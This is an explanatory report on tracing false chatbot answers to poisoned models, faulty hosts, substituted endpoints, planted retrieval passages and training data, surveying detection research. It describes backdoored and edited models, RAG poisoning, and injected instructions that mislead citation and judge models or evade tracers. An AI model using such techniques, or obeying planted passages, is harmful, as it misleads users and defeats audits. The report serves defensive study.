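Researchers staged all of these attacks. PoisonGPT and the abandoned names came closest to real conditions, because they involved a public website and live cloud services. Researchers ran the adapter, compression and template attacks on their own computers, apart from the test of the hub's scanners.

Attackers use model hubs and software packages to spread malicious code, but as of autumn 2026 there seems to be no well-documented case of an outsider altering a downloadable model, adapter or template to spread a false claim among real users. One reason may be that publishing a web page is easier and costs less than training an adapter, and the page can reach users of any chatbot that searches the web. Stolen passwords and card numbers also bring in money more directly than false answers.

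The lack of cases may also reflect how hard they are to recognise. Malicious code can be detected when it contacts a strange server or opens a file that it shouldn't, but a false answer from an altered model looks like a hallucination, and a user who spots it probably won't suspect tampering. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the planted behaviour looks like a natural limitation of the model. An incident database would probably list such a case as an ordinary error.

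### What hashes and signatures prove

The simplest way to check a downloaded file is to compare its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, with the hash of the original. If EleutherAI publishes the hash of GPT-J and a school computes the same one from its download, the school has the same file. PoisonGPT would have failed this check. But the published hash has to come from a trustworthy place, because an attacker who controls the download page can publish a matching hash for the altered file.

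A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a specification and software for signing models. The software hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature covers a separate chat template or settings file as well as the weights.

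A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed these files and that no one has changed them since, but not that the contents are true. If the fake "EleuterAI" account had signed PoisonGPT, the signature would have been valid, and the school would still have had to notice the missing "h" in the name. A developer can also sign a model in good faith after training it on poisoned data.

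The original's signature doesn't cover a compressed file, because the compressed file has a different hash. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature only identifies the volunteer. An operator can instead download the signed original and compress it in-house. This protects against a dishonest volunteer or a swapped template, but not against the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, in which the original already contains the hidden behaviour.

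### Bills of materials and dataset manifests

A bill of materials for AI lists the parts of a product, such as the base model, adapters, datasets and software, with their versions and often their hashes. CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, are standard formats for these lists. They are mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If an adapter turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete lists can find within minutes all the products that contain it. But the list is only the supplier's declaration, and a supplier may leave out a part or not know that a merged model contains it.

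A dataset manifest records the hash of each file and, ideally, where and when the supplier collected each document. The buyer can use the hashes to confirm that they received the listed data. The dates are more useful for catching errors. For example, an answer about passport fees needs checking if the supplier copied it before the fees rose. Neither the hashes nor the dates show that a document was accurate to begin with.

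These records also don't show that a developer used the listed data to train the model. Repeating the training to check would be expensive, and Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get identical weights. Mithril's answer was to have the training computer produce a cryptographic proof that ties the weights to the data and code. Such a proof would establish which documents went into the model, but not whether those documents are accurate.

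### Testing whether one model descends from another

A supplier may claim to have trained a model independently when it is a modified copy of another. If the original contains a planted falsehood, the copy may contain it too, so an operator needs to know which model was copied.

One test uses the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Two models that started training from different random weights therefore have no reason to match unit by unit, but a model and its fine-tuned copy usually do. The tester measures how similar the two models' units are in their existing order, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again:

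p = (1 + shuffles at least as similar as the original order) / (1 + all shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles is as similar, p is 0.001, which is strong evidence that the models are related. Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder its units, so a careful tester first looks for the best-matching order and has to allow for that search when calculating p. The test also requires access to both models' weights, so it can't show whether a remote host runs the model that it names.

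Descent is not a sign of quality either. PoisonGPT would pass as a descendant of GPT-J, because it was one.

| Check | What it establishes | An altered part that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is the one that the hash describes | A model altered before its publisher computed the hash |
| Signature | Who signed the file, and that it is unchanged since | PoisonGPT, signed by "EleuterAI" |
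| Bill of materials | What the supplier says the product contains | A merged model with an undeclared ingredient |
| Dataset manifest | The data are the listed data | A dataset that was wrong when the supplier listed it |
| Descent test | Two models share an origin | An edited copy of a well-known model |

### Finding an edit in the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the false fact itself, which none of these checks does. They worked from the weights of an edited model, without the original and without knowing which question the edit affected. They trained part of the model to turn an altered table of weights into the planted answer, using 600 tables with known edits as examples. For edits made with ROME, this method produced the planted answer in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. For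 PoisonGPT, this would mean recovering "Yuri Gagarin" but not the question about the moon.

Youssef and colleagues could also undo many edits. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits any table of weights into simple components and ranks them from strongest to weakest. An edit like ROME's adds one strong component, so they removed the strongest few. At best, this restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5. The newer models seem to spread the edit over more components, which makes it harder to remove.

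The main experiments covered models with one edited fact and assumed that the investigator already knew which table to examine. A poisoned fine-tune changes many tables and may leave no such mark. If the altered model is a copy of a well-known one, comparing it with the original is easier. Subtracting EleutherAI's official weights from PoisonGPT's would give zero everywhere except in the table that the edit changed.

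## Faults in hosting, serving and outside data feeds

A model with the right hash and a valid signature can still give false answers if the company running it makes a mistake. The travel agency with the passport chatbot may send its questions to another company's endpoint, a web address that accepts a prompt and returns the model's answer. Many hosts offer endpoints for the same open model. The agency sees the model's name and its answers, but not the host's software or settings. Most faults at this stage are accidents, though some hosts secretly substitute a cheaper model.

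### How the same weights give different answers

Many hosts run models at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. Even at the same precision, two programs may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. These small differences can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the correct fee is 95, and the model gives 95 a probability of 0.451 and 80 a probability of 0.450. A rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then uses the wrong fee.

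In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 endpoints for the open model gpt-oss-120B. The six with lower precision scored an average of 5.5 points lower than the others on a maths benchmark. The figures are rough, since the paper gives its largest gap on another maths test as both 9.5 and 12.5 points.

Default settings can matter more than rounding. Some programs apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, commonly by dividing positive scores by the penalty. Suppose 95 scores 6.0 and 120 scores 5.6. If the text already contains 95 but not 120, a penalty of 1.1 lowers the score of 95 to 5.45, so 120 now has the higher score.

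In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same model weights with six programs on the same hardware. One model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied by 16.6 points. It did worst on Ollama, which by default applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 and inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.35.

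On the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, each model's score varied by only 0.38 to 1.37 points between programs. This is weak evidence that the choice of program doesn't affect accuracy, because three of the five models scored below 6 out of 100 with every program and so had few correct answers to lose. Individual answers can also change while the total stays similar.

Hosts also differ in how much text they accept, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents. If the agency sends more than the limit, some software returns an error, but other software drops the excess, which may include the passage with the new passport fee.

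### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up questions usually went to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

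The second bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, and some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third was a sampling bug, which would be harder for a reader to notice. Before picking a token, the software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and sometimes dropped the best one. Suppose the model gives 95 a probability of 90%, 80 a probability of 6% and all other answers 4%. If the software drops 95, the old fee of 80 has a 60% chance of appearing, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

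Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many answers contained factual errors. The 16% is the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, and many of those requests may still have produced correct answers.

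### Kimi models on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, the developer of the open Kimi models, tests how well other hosts run them. Its verifier sends the same requests to a host and to Moonshot's own service, then compares when the model calls a tool and whether the call is valid, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reported that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts.

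Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* identifies wrong sampling settings as the cause of many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. It also describes a "widespread" gap between Moonshot's service and those of other hosts. A newer version of the verifier includes long maths problems, because short tests can miss damage from low precision. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, far more computing time than most customers could devote to checking a host.

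Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other hosts look worse. But an engineer working with vLLM, a popular program for running models, also found a large gap. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Kimi K2 running on vLLM made 218 valid tool calls on a test of about 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

The main cause was the chat template. vLLM, an open-source project, left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a proper reply. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings that its code declares by name. Moonshot's code had not declared the setting that adds this marker, so Moonshot had to correct its files. With this and other fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000.

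Moonshot's verifier counts tool calls rather than false statements, but a failed call can lead to a false statement. For example, an assistant whose search call fails may answer from what it learned in training and give an outdated passport fee.

### A two-sample test for endpoints

An outsider can compare an endpoint with a model's published weights without access to the host's computers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could come from the same source. It works as follows:

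1. The tester chooses a set of prompts, 25 in the main experiments, and runs the published weights on a trusted computer to collect about 10 answers per prompt, or 250 in total.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint with the same settings and collects another 250 answers.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both have the same token.
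4. It averages these counts and computes D = (average within the reference answers) + (average within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average between the two sets).
5. It shuffles the 500 answers into two new sets many times, computes D each time, and checks how often chance alone produces a value as large as the real one.

Suppose the average count is 20 within the reference answers, 24 within the endpoint's answers and 18 between the two sets. Then D is 20 + 24 − (2 × 18) = 8. If both sets came from the same source, D would be close to zero. If four of 999 shuffles reach 8, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference.

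In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. They compared each endpoint's answers with answers from the published weights and found that 11 endpoints differed. With an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressed weights and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written.

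A flagged endpoint does not necessarily give more false answers. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Passing a test doesn't prove that the weights are identical, either. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of two models. The rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but typically 100 from a local copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. Ordinary benchmarks can't easily replace these tests, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed and original models scored about the same.

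### Substituted models

A dishonest host can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution much harder to detect. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected distance is

D(partial) = ρ² × D(full)

because D is a squared distance. At 10% substitution, D is only 1% of its value at full substitution, which a sample of a few hundred answers can easily miss.

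*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. A local copy of that model scores each answer:

z = Σ(surprise − expected surprise) / √Σ(variance of surprise)

The sums run over the answer's tokens, and a token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the software first picks the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are) that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

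With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method caught the main substitute in 33–100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and the type of request. It flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, including the one from 2024, caught none of the substitutions in this comparison, though TokenRhythm used its own adapted versions of them. Even with 400 requests, API-TAIL could not detect Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform standing in for Qwen3.8-27B in ordinary, longer answers. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models.

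Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and audited eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. A fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its replies to selected questions, matched 11 of the endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. In a check on endpoints whose true models were known, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model. A two-sample test missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67% in the same check.

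In the audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on the medical benchmark MedQA correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. Substitution may not explain the drop, because the tool identified all three endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one match was less close. All three agreed with the official answers on almost the same share of questions, about 50%, so a common supplier or setting may be responsible. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A substitute can also score well. Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller seems to have served as GPT-4o-mini, came within 1.68 points of the real model on difficult science questions.

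Only two of these studies directly tested factual knowledge:

| Source | What it measured | Evidence on false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pape and colleagues | Scores on maths, science, code and factual questions | Factual scores varied by up to 1.37 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fingerprints, safety and scores, including medical questions | One model's medical accuracy fell by about 47 points, cause unknown |
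| Gao, Wang and Yu | Mainly maths and code scores, speed and cost | Indirect |
| Gao, Liang and Guestrin | Differences in the text of answers | A partial link to coding accuracy |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers unlikely to come from the advertised model | None |
| Moonshot AI and vLLM | Tool calls | None |
| Anthropic | Share of requests affected by one bug | No error rate |

### Wrong data from outside services

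A sound model on a reliable host can still receive wrong information from another company. As of October 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of an assistant giving false answers because of a search supplier's stale index, a faulty price or weather service, or mismatched embeddings. Such faults probably happen, but operators have little reason to publish them, and users can't tell from a wrong answer what caused it. The examples of these faults below are therefore invented.

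A search supplier might stop updating its copy of the passport office's website. Its service would still respond normally, but with the old fee of 80. The agency could test for this by publishing a page with a code that changes daily and searching for the code through the supplier. This would show whether the supplier still updates that page, but not whether it updates other sites.

A price service can return a wrong number in the right format. Suppose the agency converts the fee of 95 at a rate of 1.10, which gives 104.50. If the service supplies the rate for the opposite direction, about 0.91, the result is 86.36. A check for impossible values would pass either rate, but a comparison with the previous day's rate would show a 17% fall. A weather service could make a similar mistake by labelling a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius, or by repeating yesterday's reading with today's date.

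A connector, the software that passes requests and results between a model and a tool, can cause an error when the format of the data it passes changes. If a fee service switches from reporting a fee as 95 dollars to 9,500 cents and the connector leaves out the unit, the model may state a fee of $9,500. A fixed format that includes units and rejects unexpected fields would prevent this.

The closest documented case comes from the Kimi tests on vLLM. The name of each Kimi tool call should follow a particular pattern, but conversation histories from other systems sometimes used a different one. The model copied that pattern, and vLLM discarded otherwise valid calls because it couldn't parse their names. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old calls before passing them to the model. The case shows that a change of format can make tool calls fail, but not that anyone received a false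 answer as a result.

### Mismatched embedding versions

An operator can also break search by upgrading the encoder without rebuilding the index. Suppose the old encoder gives a page about passport fees the embedding (1, 0) and a page about passport photos (0, 1), and the new encoder swaps the two. Each works well by itself. But if the index still contains the old embeddings and the new encoder turns a question about fees into (0, 1), the photo page scores 1 and the fee page scores 0. This mismatch can affect every question at once, unlike an ordinary ranking error.

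If the index and the queries use encoder versions that produce embeddings of different lengths, the software will usually stop with an error. If the lengths are the same, the search still returns the usual number of passages. A partial upgrade is harder to notice because pages added since the change rank properly while older ones become difficult to find. The operator can store the encoder's version with the index and block searches when the versions differ. Running a few questions with known correct pages after each update, including some old pages, would also catch most mismatches.

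## Tracing an answer to the retrieved passages

Suppose a chatbot says a passport renewal costs 120 when the correct fee is 95. If the false figure came from a retrieved passage, the operator can delete it, but has to find it first. The model may have received anywhere from five to fifty passages, and the answer doesn't always cite the one that caused the error.

### What to record at the time of the answer

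An operator can seldom reconstruct a search, because pages and indexes change and the same question may bring up different passages an hour later. The system therefore has to save the passages it retrieves as it answers. It should also save both the user's question and the search query, since many systems rewrite the question before searching. If someone asks "And what does renewal cost?" in a conversation about passports and the system searches for "visa renewal cost", the fault is in the rewriting, even if every passage is accurate.

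For each passage, the system should save the address, the rank, the score, the date of the page and the date the system copied it. The dates can reveal that a passage giving a fee as 80 comes from an old copy of a page that now lists 95.

The most important item to log is the exact text the model received. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a tracing method that starts from a log of the ranked list of passages, the passages the software put into the prompt, the full prompt, the answer, and each passage's position in the prompt. Software may retrieve ten passages and drop four to save space, and a passage that never reached the model can't have caused the answer. The log requires no extra model calls, but it stores users' questions, so privacy rules may limit how long the operator can keep it.

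### Why a citation is weak evidence

Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages that match it, so the model may never have read the pages it cites. In other systems, the model inserts citations as it writes and can pick the wrong one. Audits of search assistants have found many links to pages that don't fully support the claim.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can identify the passages behind an answer. For each question, they planted five false passages using the PoisonedRAG attack and retrieved 50 passages. They then showed a model the numbered passages and the false answer, and asked which five passages had led to it. On three benchmarks, 61–74% of the passages that Llama 3.1 8B named were planted, compared with 77–88% for GPT-4o. When the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted text, GPT-4o's figure fell to 37–55%.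 A strong model's citations can therefore help trace a false answer, but an attacker can make them less reliable by adding a short instruction to the planted text.

### Deleting a passage

A removal test measures the effect of a passage directly. The operator takes the logged prompt, deletes passage i and computes how much less likely the same answer becomes:

score(i) = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i)

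If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer 120 from 0.90 to 0.01, the passage's score is log 0.90 − log 0.01 = 4.5. A score near zero means deleting the passage made little difference. Wang and colleagues use the probabilities without the logarithm, but the test works the same way. For commercial models that don't provide probabilities, the operator can generate a new answer without the passage and compare its wording with the original.

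The rest of the prompt should stay the same. If the operator deletes the passage from the search corpus and searches again, another passage takes its place, and the new passage may itself change the answer. If the answer is long, the operator should test only the sentence about the fee, because the other sentences also affect the total probability.

The test fails when two passages contain the same falsehood. Suppose passages A and B both give the fee as 120, while C is about passport photos. The probability of the answer 120 is 0.90 if the model reads A, B or both, and 0.01 if it reads neither. Deleting A or B alone leaves the probability at 0.90 because the other passage is still there, so both score zero, as does the harmless C. This happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where only 24–34% of the passages that the removal test flagged were planted.

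### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by testing each passage in the company of different subsets of the others. One way to compute them is to start with no passages, add them one at a time in every possible order, and record how much each one raises the log-probability of the answer when it arrives:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
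| A, B, C | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

Whichever false passage comes first gets the credit, so A and B each receive half of the total and C receives nothing. For n passages, with v(S) as the log-probability of the answer when the model reads only the passages in S, the same average is

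φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i.

A simpler test is to give the model each passage alone and measure how likely the false answer is. This would catch both A and B, but it misses passages that produce the false answer only in combination. Suppose the passport office's page says that the fee was 95 until September, and a planted page says that it then rose by 25. The false answer, 120, depends on both pages. Shapley values would assign equal responsibility to the planted page and the accurate one, because they measure influence rather than truth, so someone still has to check which of the influential passages is false.

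### The cost in model calls

Exact Shapley values require a call for every subset of passages, so five passages need 32 calls and 50 would need too many to run. Researchers therefore average each passage's contribution over a random sample of orders. Wang and colleagues' TracLLM reduces the number of calls further by testing groups of passages. It scores the groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until each group contains one passage. The table shows approximate numbers of calls, calculated from the steps of each method.

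| Method | 50 passages | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 50 | 200 |
| Each passage deleted once | 51 | 201 |
| Exact Shapley values | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶⁰ |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| TracLLM's group search with 20 orders | 760 | 1,160 |

On Natural Questions, with 50 passages, TracLLM took 144 seconds per answer, and computing Shapley values from 20 orderings of the passages took 304 seconds. With both methods, 89% of the passages named were planted. Testing each passage alone took 1.8 seconds and reached 87%, so the slower methods gained little when there were five planted passages and each could cause the false answer by itself.

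TracLLM's advantage over the single-passage test was larger in harder cases. When each question had one planted passage, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the single-passage test. Another experiment used two planted passages. One contrasted a true claim from Wikipedia with a false claim from an entertainment magazine, and the other contained an instruction to believe the magazine. TracLLM found 91% of these passages, while the single-passage test found 36%.

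TracLLM always flags a fixed number of passages, five by default. If only one passage caused the false answer, at least four of the five are false positives, so an operator shouldn't delete them all without reading them.

### Methods for finding planted passages

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for cases in which a user has reported a wrong answer. It retrieves the top five passages and asks a language model, one passage at a time, whether the passage is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the passages that the model flags and searches again, until it has five that the model has not flagged. If planted passages fill the first set of results and clean ones fill the second, this takes ten calls to the model. Without the repeated search,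 planted passages ranked sixth or seventh would move up once the operator had deleted the first five.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones. It should also catch an honest but outdated page, since it doesn't ask the judge about the author's intention, but the researchers tested only planted text. To check whether the flagged passages caused the error, the operator can delete them and ask the original question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack did not cause it.

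*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a later method that combines three scores for each passage: its similarity to the question, how well it lets a small model predict the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then sorts the passages into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as planted. Because it always labels one group as planted, the operator has to rule out other causes of the error separately.

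*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), introduced a method called TRACE that doesn't need a reported error. It runs before the model answers, but it traces tokens instead of simply filtering passages. For each token in a passage, it computes

influence = ‖∇ log p("Yes, the answer is:" | passage)‖

which measures how strongly a small change in the numbers representing that token would affect the probability of the quoted words. TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the test with those words as the target. If influential words recur again, it raises an alarm, and the words often include the attacker's false answer. The calculation requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

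The results below come from different experiments, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | Success | False alarms | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | Found 79–89% of planted passages | 11–22% of the passages it named | 96–144 seconds |
| RAGForensics | Found 97–100% of planted passages | Up to 2.7% of clean passages | 5–17 seconds in Chen and colleagues' test |
| RAGOrigin | Found at least 99% of planted passages | Up to 3% of clean passages | About 2 seconds on eight processors |
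| TRACE, balanced setting | Detected 88% of attacks | 13% of questions without an attack | 1–9 seconds |

Chen and colleagues also reported detection rates above 90% and false-alarm rates below 10%, but with different settings. When several honest passages agreed on the answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%, though this test used only 17 sets of passages. Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, 100,000 questions would produce about 88 correct alarms and 13,000 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step before a closer check.

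### Attackers who expect to be traced

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested RAGForensics against attackers who knew how it worked. In one test, the attackers added a sentence to each planted passage claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer. In another, they added the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted passages.

In the *Who Taught the Lie?* experiments, RAGForensics did much worse on four other attacks, which made the system refuse to answer. It missed 54–87% of their passages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in those passages, which misled the judge as well. RAGForensics missed at most 1% of the passages from five attacks that planted false answers, but an attacker spreading misinformation might be able to use the same kind of instruction. RAGOrigin missed almost none of the passages from any of the nine attacks,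 and its developers report that it also withstood three attacks designed to evade it.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values identifies every passage in a set that causes a false answer, provided that it reports enough passages. The proof assumes that the false answer appears exactly when at least one passage from the set is present, or exactly when all of them are. Real models don't fit these conditions as neatly, and TracLLM uses sampled orders of passages in practice, so the proof suggests that evading detection is difficult but doesn't rule it out.

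TRACE is the easiest to avoid because it depends on repetition across passages. It was not built for attacks that plant a single passage, and it may not cover attacks whose passages word the false answer differently. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who plant fewer passages succeed less often. That was true of PoisonedRAG, but ToxicRAG usually succeeded with a single passage.

An operator can also look for the words within a passage that caused a wrong answer. RAGCharacter masks whole passages in the logged prompt, then sentences, then phrases, and runs the model again each time. In Cui and Liu's example, a system names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the method traces the error to part of the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney". The operator can then correct that sentence without deleting the rest of a long document. Each round tests at most five passages, five sentences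 and 12 phrases, then shortens the phrase in six steps. By default the method stops after three rounds, so if someone has planted five copies of the same claim, it could stop before finding them all.

### From the passage to its author

In a company's own document store, the passage's identifier should lead to the file, the account that uploaded it and the upload time. A version history can show which edit introduced the false sentence. The operator can then check everything else from that account, which may include passages aimed at questions nobody has asked yet.

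On the open web, the address identifies only the site that the system retrieved, and that site may have copied the claim. An investigator can search for an unusual phrase from the passage and compare the oldest copies in web archives. The oldest archived copy shows that the claim existed by that date, but the archive may have missed an earlier page. Publishers can also change the date on a page, and domain records often hide the owner's name, so the investigator can often trace the claim only to an account name or a web address.

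Finding out who wrote a passage doesn't reveal what the writer intended. Wang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke in a Reddit comment, whose author had no reason to expect that a search engine would repeat it as a cooking tip. If the passage is an old copy of the passport office's page, its author made no mistake.

### When a product hides its searches

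Outside researchers usually have no log and can't delete a passage from somebody else's prompt, but they can check whether an answer repeats a page's odd wording, misspelt name or invented detail. If it does, that page or a copy of it is probably the source. A false fee of 120 by itself is weaker evidence, because several pages may contain it.

Researchers who control a web page can run a removal test without access to the product's internals. They publish a harmless invented claim on the page, ask about it repeatedly, then delete or change the page and ask again. If the claim appears in 18 of 20 answers before the change and 2 of 20 afterwards, that is strong evidence that the answers relied on the page, especially if answers about a second invented claim, on a page left unchanged, stay the same. If the answers don't change, the product may still be using a saved copy. The website's access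 log can show when a company's software fetched the page, but not whether the text reached the model or affected an answer.

When a page belongs to somebody else, researchers can run similar searches, give the results to the same model through its developer's programming interface, and delete passages one by one. This can show that the page is able to cause the false answer, but only the operator's log can show whether it did so in the original conversation, because the product may have used another query, other passages or different instructions.

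## Tracing an answer to the training data

If a chatbot gives the passport fee as 120 and no retrieved passage mentions that figure, the model may have learned it in training. The investigator then has billions of documents to consider instead of fifty, and deleting one has no effect until somebody retrains the model. An investigator can ask three different questions about a suspect document:

- Does the training corpus contain the claim?
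- Does the answer resemble the document in wording or meaning?
- Would the model have answered differently if it had trained without the document?

Only the last question concerns cause. A page that gives the fee as 120 may have made no difference if thousands of others gave it as 95, and a model can hallucinate a fee that happens to match a page in its corpus. Searching a corpus takes far less computation than retraining a model, so many tools look for matching or similar text and do not establish what caused the answer.

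### Searching trillions of tokens for exact wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that searches a model's entire training corpus for the wording of its answers. The tool works with the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The training data for the largest of the three models it covered contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning examples.

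The tool is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the places where "renewal costs 120" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and keeps halving what remains. For 4.6 trillion entries this takes about 42 steps. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole phrase, the search ends where the phrase would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries starts with the longest beginning of the phrase that occurs anywhere in the corpus. The tool therefore needs only one lookup from each position in the answer to find all the longest matches.

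Most matches are short and uninteresting, so the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in Liu and colleagues' test, it keeps 23 matches. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25. Search and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

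A match shows that the corpus contains those words. In one example, a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The reader can open a matching page, see its web address and judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. A page that reads "It is a myth that renewing a passport costs 120" rejects the false claim but still contains it word for word.

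Finding no match is weak evidence that a claim is missing from the training data, because the data may word it differently. "You'll pay 120 to renew your passport" means the same as "Renewing a passport costs 120", but the sentences share no two consecutive words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes the same weakness in computer code, where renaming variables breaks up passages that would otherwise match. With excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source.

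Searching by meaning can find some reworded sources. The best method in *DataDignity* (2026) had a recall of 77.2% within its first ten results on plain queries, but 44.4% on queries with disguised wording. Even a perfect search would show only that a document resembles the answer.

### How influence functions estimate a document's effect

A developer could test whether a document caused an answer by training the model again without it, but not for billions of documents one at a time. Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimate the result from the finished model:

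influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

The gradient ∇L(document) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on the document rises as that weight increases. ∇L(answer) does the same for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to weights that the rest of the corpus tightly constrains. Removing the document from a corpus of N documents should raise the loss on the answer by about influence / N.

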